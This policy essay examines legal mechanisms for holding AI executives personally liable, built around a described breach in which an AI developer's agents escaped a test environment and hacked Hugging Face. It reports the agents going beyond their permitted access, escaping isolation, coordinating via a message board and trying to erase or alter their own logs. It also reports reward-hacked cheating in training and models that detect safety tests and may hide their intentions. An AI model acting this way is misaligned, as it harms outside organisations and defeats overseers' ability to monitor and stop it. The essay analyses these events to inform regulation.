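Tsetis discloses that he invests in Anthropic and xAI. Penalizing executives could still serve his interests, though that doesn't make him wrong. A penalty on executives costs investors less than an equally severe one on the company would. He also expects accountability to increase consumers' trust, which would make his shares more valuable.

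An article on Common Dreams, a progressive, reader-funded news site, argues that prosecutors don't need a new law to charge AI leaders. It suggests that if an AI system hacked a city's traffic controls and caused fatal crashes, state prosecutors could charge the leaders responsible. The author prefers this to a federal regulator because he distrusts the people President Trump would appoint to run one. He compares the leaders to drunk drivers, whom we jail because they make an accident much more likely.

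The comparison works better as an argument for new legislation. Police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anybody because legislators made it a crime to drive above a fixed blood-alcohol level. No law sets an equivalent limit for an AI test. Until one does, a state prosecutor would usually have to wait for deaths and then prove that a particular executive was reckless. The article makes such a prosecution sound much simpler than it is.

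### Proposals that stop at the company

The most developed proposal for a new crime leaves executives out. Darryl Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, suggests an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. The system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
2. The company developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment, so a test like ExploitGym would qualify.

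The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe takes this structure from the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud, under which a large organisation must show it had reasonable procedures. He describes his version as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

Slabe considers two alternatives. The first, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would treat a company's AI much like an employee, so that its actions count as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt, and that a court would still need to find a guilty state of mind somewhere. The second is strict criminal liability, which he rejects because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He is more sympathetic to strict liability in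 civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims.

Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI would have to defend its decisions in court, including its responders' advice in June that the hacking test did not have to stop. The case would not need the cooperation of Hugging Face, which chose to work with OpenAI instead of suing. But if legislators copied the $1bn damage threshold in California's SB 53, the breach would be too small to qualify.

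Slabe cites *Park* and *Dotterweich* as evidence that American law already accepts offences of this kind, but both defendants in those cases were individuals, while the defendants under his proposal would be companies. He went further as a policy adviser in Australia, where he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that exposed officers to up to 25 years in prison if their negligence caused a death.

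It is reasonable to treat companies and individuals differently because a company has the records and can afford lawyers, while an individual may have neither. The UK Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof for senior managers. If Congress wanted to add executives to Slabe's offence, it would be fairer to leave the burden of proof with the prosecution in their cases.

Other federal proposals focus on auditing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Slabe adds that it includes incident reporting. Neither source describes any personal duty for an executive. Slabe argues that the public would learn more about what happened from better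 reports, but that the reports could not condemn it as wrong.

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the developer and its models. If the evaluator found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1bn of damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other federal agency could order a developer to stop.

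The draft would regulate Anthropic itself. Because the draft sets high thresholds and allows only one route to a court order, it would suit a developer that wants few interruptions. The developer could also pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not compromise the evaluator's independence. Tom's Hardware describes no provision that would make an executive personally liable for a dangerous release, but, as with the Hawley–Murphy bill, an executive who knowingly defied the judge's order could be in contempt.

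Hawley's earlier bills also target companies. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could sue the company, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office. His GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves. It has made more progress than most AI bills, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). So senators of both parties will support criminal liability for AI companies when the victims are children and the forbidden conduct is specific.

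### The case against new liability

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site RedState, compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to holding a car manufacturer liable for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison is a fair objection to Florida's proposal, which could punish a developer for what a user decided to do. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no outside criminal was involved.

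Legal experts at a panel in Washington in October made a more careful version of the objection, warning against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). They also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, pointed out that the law already focuses on what the company did, whatever the model did.

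The most common political objection is competition with China. RedState predicts that heavy liability would discourage American AI development, and Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made similar arguments at the September hearing. The objection is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill than the Hawley–Murphy bill. A pause would halt advanced American development while Chinese companies continued, unless the two governments agreed otherwise. Sanders accepts that he would need China's cooperation and compares it to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. A duty to take reasonable precautions against hacking would burden a careful company far less, and AI agents that attack strangers do little to help the United States compete.

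Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wants to give developers more legal protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from tort claims (civil claims for harm) over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball worries that courts would otherwise write AI policy one lawsuit at a time, without technical expertise and long after the event, which would make it hard for developers to know in advance what standard they must meet.

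That is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone, and the protection would give developers a reason to submit to outside checks. The main danger is that the private bodies would compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to take away their licences. But Ball's proposal conflicts less with personal liability than it seems. It concerns claims over misuse by customers, so it would not have covered OpenAI's own test, and protection from civil claims wouldn't stop a legislature from punishing an executive who lied to the certifying body.

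The Illinois bill *SB3444* would similarly limit developers' liability. The harms it covers include those caused by an AI system that "acts with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. These are close to the cases that Hawley and Murphy want prosecutors to pursue.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and prefers September's White House accord, which he called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Hawley also objects to the companies' own proposals that they help write the regulations and receive an exemption from competition law so that they can work together.

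OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", though Altman had declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. The company did not endorse personal liability. According to RedState, any such proposal has a better chance in the next Congress than in this one. Even then, overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

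## Which mechanisms could work at an AI developer?

Rules from older industries are most likely to work at an AI developer if they apply before anything goes wrong. One executive should control the money and staff that safety depends on, and a named person should have to approve a dangerous test before it starts or restarts. Punishing leaders after a disaster is harder, because a prosecutor usually has to show that a rule was broken, that this clearly led to the harm, and what the executive knew or could have done. The public record of the Hugging Face breach contains very little evidence on these points.

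### What the older regimes rely on

Six conditions make personal liability workable in banks, drug factories, airlines and nuclear plants. A written safety standard exists, someone has the power to stop work, and a regulator can inspect the company's work. Investigators can often trace harm to a decision, past failures show what to expect, and the courts have jurisdiction over the people in charge. Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

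A drug inspector can compare a batch of tablets with a specification, but there is no accepted specification for a safe frontier model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) call the dangerous properties of such models "murky and contested". Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a model that deceives its developers in an experiment would also do so in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore recommend regulating a developer's procedures and activities more than the properties of each model.

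Standards for procedures are more developed. Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that developers plan how to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that such guidance already has legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and not just by what was usual. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

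A claimant suing a company that had no plan to halt would have to persuade a court that the guidance sets the standard and that the missing plan caused the harm, so Kierans and colleagues go too far in claiming that the company would be liable for any damage that followed. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's account did not settle what standards the industry should adopt. But a regulator could write rules for isolating agents, testing a shutdown and passing on alerts without first deciding what makes a model safe.

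Giving someone the power to stop work is the easiest condition to meet. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every developer publish who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent. The answer would have to include a name, a start date, a number that outsiders can check, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that no one has done so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

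OpenAI has moved partway towards this. Under its new procedures, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The power to stop work belongs to whoever is on call, but OpenAI doesn't name an executive in its report who would answer for how they use it.

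One person also could not watch everything. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise them in detail. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,200 agents in the July breach would have taken 200 hours. Some stops therefore have to be automatic, and the named person would answer for whether anyone had set them up and tested them.

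Outsiders see much less of an AI developer than a bank supervisor sees of a bank. The three people who investigated the breach for METR worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that evaluators with this access would still lack bank supervisors' independent funding, their known series of steps from a question to an order, and their power to act, for example by freezing a product.

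LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that under the main US proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that audit them. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. The idea is sound in principle, but insurers who cover directors and officers have done little to monitor companies, so a law would probably have to require inspections as well.

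Even with good access, inspectors may not learn what a model would do, because a model, unlike a batch of tablets, may behave differently when it is inspected. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that models increasingly notice safety tests and could hide their intentions (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

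Causation is the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI could reconstruct its agents' actions almost minute by minute, but finding the human decision that led to them is much harder. In one training task, an agent found a way to copy the hidden answer, and the training process rewarded it for this. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the breach. Somebody who designed the training may therefore have made the decisive mistake, rather than whoever approved the July tests.

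The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether the agents' misbehaviour comes from particular training runs, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The agents also tried to erase or alter their own logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that a separate system record what an agent does, much as a bank does not let traders settle their own trades.

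Few past failures are on record, but the number is growing quickly. An attack in May forced the software registry RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups, and independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, according to Dickinson Wright. OpenAI is investigating. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An executive can no longer plausibly call such an incident unforeseeable. But developers hold most of this evidence, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the senators to make them disclose their incident logs.

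American courts can easily reach the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who work in the United States. Those courts would struggle to reach a developer in China, or an anonymous group that modifies a model after its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

### The breach under six older rules

No court or regulator has applied any of the rules in the table to the Hugging Face breach. The table is an original analysis based on the accounts by OpenAI and METR, and its last column is a prediction. The prediction assumes that each rule applied to AI developers in 2026 and that a law required them to keep their agents inside the test environment. The second assumption is a large one, because no existing AI law clearly imposes that duty.

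| Rule | Who would answer | What the authorities would have to prove | Missing from the public record | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility | The senior manager in charge of testing or its infrastructure | The manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the escape or stop it continuing | Who ran that area, and what they heard before 7 July | A plausible case over the restart, and a modest fine |
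| Executive certification | The chief executive | A signed statement about controls was false, and the signer was careless or knew | Whether any senior person had checked the controls | No criminal case, but possibly a civil one |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Any officer with authority to prevent the escape, up to the chief executive | The officer had that authority and failed to prevent it | Who could have paid for better isolation or cancelled the tests | A conviction is possible, but prosecutors would probably not bring charges |
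| Qualified Person release | The specialist who certified the test | They signed without checking it against the specification | Whether anybody approved the restart, and why | A delay in July, and liability only for a careless signature |
| Accountable executive | The chief executive | The company's safety system was deficient | Who was allowed to accept the risk of the tests | A penalty for the company and none for the executive |
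| Deliberate misconduct rule | Anyone involved, at any level | The person knew they were causing a violation, or knowingly gave false information | Internal messages, especially from May | No case on the known facts |

The restart on 7 July would be the manager's hardest decision to defend under the UK duty of responsibility. Before that, a manager who had heard nothing could argue that it was reasonable to leave alerts to trained responders. But by 5 July, agents had taken over an internal service so thoroughly that OpenAI had to rebuild it. A competent manager would have asked what the agents had been using the service for, and the responders who handled the June alert already knew about the message board. The manager would reply that staff had fixed every weakness they knew of and that the agents then escaped through a different one, which might reduce the penalty but wouldn't explain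 why nobody asked how the agents had used the service.

The outcome under executive certification would depend on the wording. Suppose that on 30 June the chief executive had certified that serious alerts reach someone with the power to stop the work. That could have been true, since an alert had reached the on-call staff three days earlier and they had decided to let the test continue. If the chief executive had instead certified that controls kept agents off the internet, the certificate would have been false. Agents had reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team had seen forbidden access at around that time. A chief executive who signed without asking that team would look careless, but a prosecutor would have no evidence of a deliberate lie.

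The responsible corporate officer doctrine is the broadest of these mechanisms. A jury could convict a chief executive who had never heard of ExploitGym if she had the authority to prevent the escape. She could argue that nobody can guard against an unknown flaw in another company's software. Prosecutors would answer that she could have paid for a second layer of isolation or cancelled the test. But they would probably not charge an executive who knew nothing, given their past caution and current federal policy.

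A Qualified Person would have had to investigate the takeover of the internal service before certifying another test. That would probably have delayed the restart, but it might not have prevented the breach, because the Qualified Person could have closed every known security hole and then properly certified the test. However, the agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after testing resumed and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. If the specification had required a small trial run with someone monitoring the network, OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding the new hole in time to prevent the breach.

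Under aviation's accountable-executive rule, the executive would probably not have been penalised, because the rule creates no personal offence. The regulator could instead have penalised OpenAI for not deciding in advance who could accept the risk of the tests. If OpenAI had decided this, the responders on 27 June would have known whom to call.

The nuclear industry's deliberate misconduct rule is the least likely to lead to a case. OpenAI switched off safeguards on purpose, but it did so to measure what its models could do and did not intend them to escape. Its account of June and July describes misjudgement. What happened in May is less clear, because OpenAI hasn't explained what the internal team did after seeing the forbidden internet access. If someone on that team knew that a rule prohibited the access and still let it continue, they could be banned from the industry. The rule would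 then punish the person who noticed the problem but not executives who had never heard of it.

### Before the harm or after it

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A stop order that day might have prevented the breach, while punishment could only have followed it. For some AI harms, acting afterwards may not help. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, for example, the developer can't recall it as a carmaker would recall a car. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. They cite a United Nations scientific panel's warning that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

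A duty that applies beforehand is also easier to enforce. If OpenAI had needed written approval to restart, a manager who skipped it would have broken the rule on 7 July, whatever the agents did next. Investigators would only have to check whether the manager had signed, instead of tracing the breach back through months of training.

The weakness of such duties is that companies can satisfy them on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, to show whether checking is keeping up. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has dealt with the problems found in the last one, but they don't claim that review should always be quicker. The two figures would be a useful warning but a poor basis for a fine, because a slow review may be thorough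 or merely understaffed. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect companies to game the figures.

A legislature would still need penalties for executives who lie to a regulator, defy an order to stop or ignore a written warning. Such conduct often leaves a written record, as Jes Staley's did.

Compensation is a separate matter, and the company should pay it. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability for AI companies might not work, could discourage open-source models, and might push the companies into competing with their own customers. Business leaders are also divided. At a Reuters conference in December, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz called for model creators to take more responsibility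 but did not know who should pay for attacks (*AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs*, 2026). A legislature can make an executive responsible for approving tests without first settling these questions.

### Models the public never sees

Most rules for dangerous products take effect when a company sells the product. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, though OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The trouble also began before the hacking tests, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to get around its internet block because it couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task. A duty that applied only to public releases, or only to hacking tests, would not have covered that warning sign.

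Kierans and colleagues expect the gap to grow. They cite research suggesting that developers may use their best models internally for long periods to help build the next ones, with less and less human oversight and without regulators being able to see it. The duty should therefore start when a model gets tools or network access, because that is when it can affect anyone else. An executive would not have to sign for an isolated model that only answers arithmetic questions.

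Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require approval for any training run above a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan show why such a threshold is hard to set. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. They suggest regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing each year. This would cover internal prototypes as well as released products, but a small company with a very efficient method could still fall below the spending threshold.

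Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each agent to have a named owner, a written purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Separate forms for 1,200 short-lived agents would achieve little. One entry for the whole test would be more practical, as long as it stated whether the agents could communicate with one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, so anyone comparing such an entry with the message board would have seen at once that the isolation had failed.

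### Immature standards and hidden incidents

One objection is that nobody can fairly be punished for falling short of a standard that experts haven't agreed on. This is a good argument against convicting an executive for releasing an "unsafe" model, but a much weaker one against penalising an executive who restarts a test without finding out why the last one failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the executive had the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. Leaders judged by outcomes may avoid worthwhile but risky decisions, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

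A legislature should also phase in fines under a new rule. For the first year or two, a regulator could publish its findings and order improvements, but impose fines only for deception. Someone outside the company would have to write the rules, unlike the safety frameworks that California requires developers to write for themselves.

The more serious risk is that personal liability would discourage disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures when no executive faced an obvious personal penalty. If one had, the company's lawyers might have advised it to publish much less. Anthropic might then have missed its own cases, which it found only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

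The best alternative to relying on goodwill is a law that requires developers to report escapes, protects the people who report them and punishes concealment more severely than the original mistake. Aviation rules protect staff who report honest errors, and nuclear rules require directors to report defects. An AI law needs both, because executives can't report a problem to the regulator until an engineer tells them about it. Companies would probably still write more guarded public reports, so the regulator needs access to the original logs.

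### Founders and foreign laboratories

A named executive may have little independence at a company controlled by its founder, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. A founder could give the title to a subordinate, overrule them in private and let them take the blame. Aviation regulations prevent the use of a figurehead by requiring the accountable executive to control the money and staff. An AI law could go further and make anyone who overrules the executive personally responsible for that decision, whatever their title. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that the company's records name the person who overrode a warning.

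That won't catch a founder who never puts anything in writing. Requiring the company to tell the regulator before replacing the executive would help, as EU drug manufacturers must do before replacing a Qualified Person. The regulator could then ask the departing executive what had happened. An executive who expects this conversation has more reason to insist on written instructions from the founder.

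Developers could also move their work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their plan, under which developers would first publish who can stop which work, and only later sign contracts giving outsiders the power to stop it. A company facing a costly stop could then withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. A law that applies to every company selling in a market is harder to avoid. The European Union requires a Qualified Person for imported medicines too, and its AI Act already obliges most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. A country could likewise refuse market access to any large developer without an accountable executive, wherever it trains its models.

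Moving would also be expensive. The Information estimates that Anthropic signed up to $517bn of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company can't easily move the data centres it depends on. Complying with a personal duty would cost far less, so the duty alone seems unlikely to drive a major developer away. But a country can't use market access as leverage over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing there, or over a government's secret project. Only an agreement between governments could cover those.

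### The minimum text

A workable duty could be written on one page. The wording in the table combines aviation's accountable executive, the Qualified Person's signature and the UK's test of reasonable steps. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | A developer that spends more than $1bn a year on AI research must name one executive with final authority over the money, staff and computing power it uses for training, testing and internal work. Anyone who overrules the executive is responsible for that decision. The developer must notify the regulator before replacing the executive. |
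| Powers | The executive, and at least one trained person on duty at all times, can stop any run without permission. After an escape, only the executive can approve a restart, and must do so in writing. |
| Standard | Before a model gets tools or network access, the executive must make sure that the run meets the regulator's containment rules, that somebody has tested the shutdown within the last 90 days, and that staff have investigated any earlier escape. |
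| Defence | The executive is not liable if they took the steps that a competent person would have taken with the information reasonably available at the time. The regulator must prove that they did not. If a record required by these rules is missing, the executive must prove that they took the step it should have documented. |
| Sanction | The regulator may fine the executive up to 5% of the value of their shares in the developer plus one year's pay, and ban them from managing or directing a frontier developer for up to five years. It may do so even if no harm followed. Prison is reserved for knowingly deceiving the regulator or defying its order to stop. |
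| Reporting protection | The developer must report an escape within 72 hours. Nobody may punish a person for an honest mistake that they promptly reported. This does not protect deliberate violations, or a manager who ignored somebody else's report. |
| Insurance | Neither the developer nor an insurer may pay the fine. They may pay for the defence, but the executive must repay that money if a court finds deliberate deception. |

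The clause on missing records needs the most justification, since the UK Parliament decided against making senior managers prove their innocence. This clause is narrower because it shifts the burden of proof to the executive only when the company has not kept proper records, and only for steps the executive was required to document. Without it, an executive who ignored a warning would be safer if the warning had never been recorded.

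The fine is based on the value of a leader's shares because many founders take small salaries. The chief executive in the earlier invented example owned $2bn of her company, so a 5% fine would be $100m. That is more than the roughly $80m needed to deter her from skipping a required test, assuming the regulator catches half of those who do. If it caught only one in ten, the necessary sanction would rise to about $400m, and the ban would have to provide the rest of the deterrence. The ban covers "directing" a developer as well as managing one because a founder with voting control could otherwise resign and keep giving orders.
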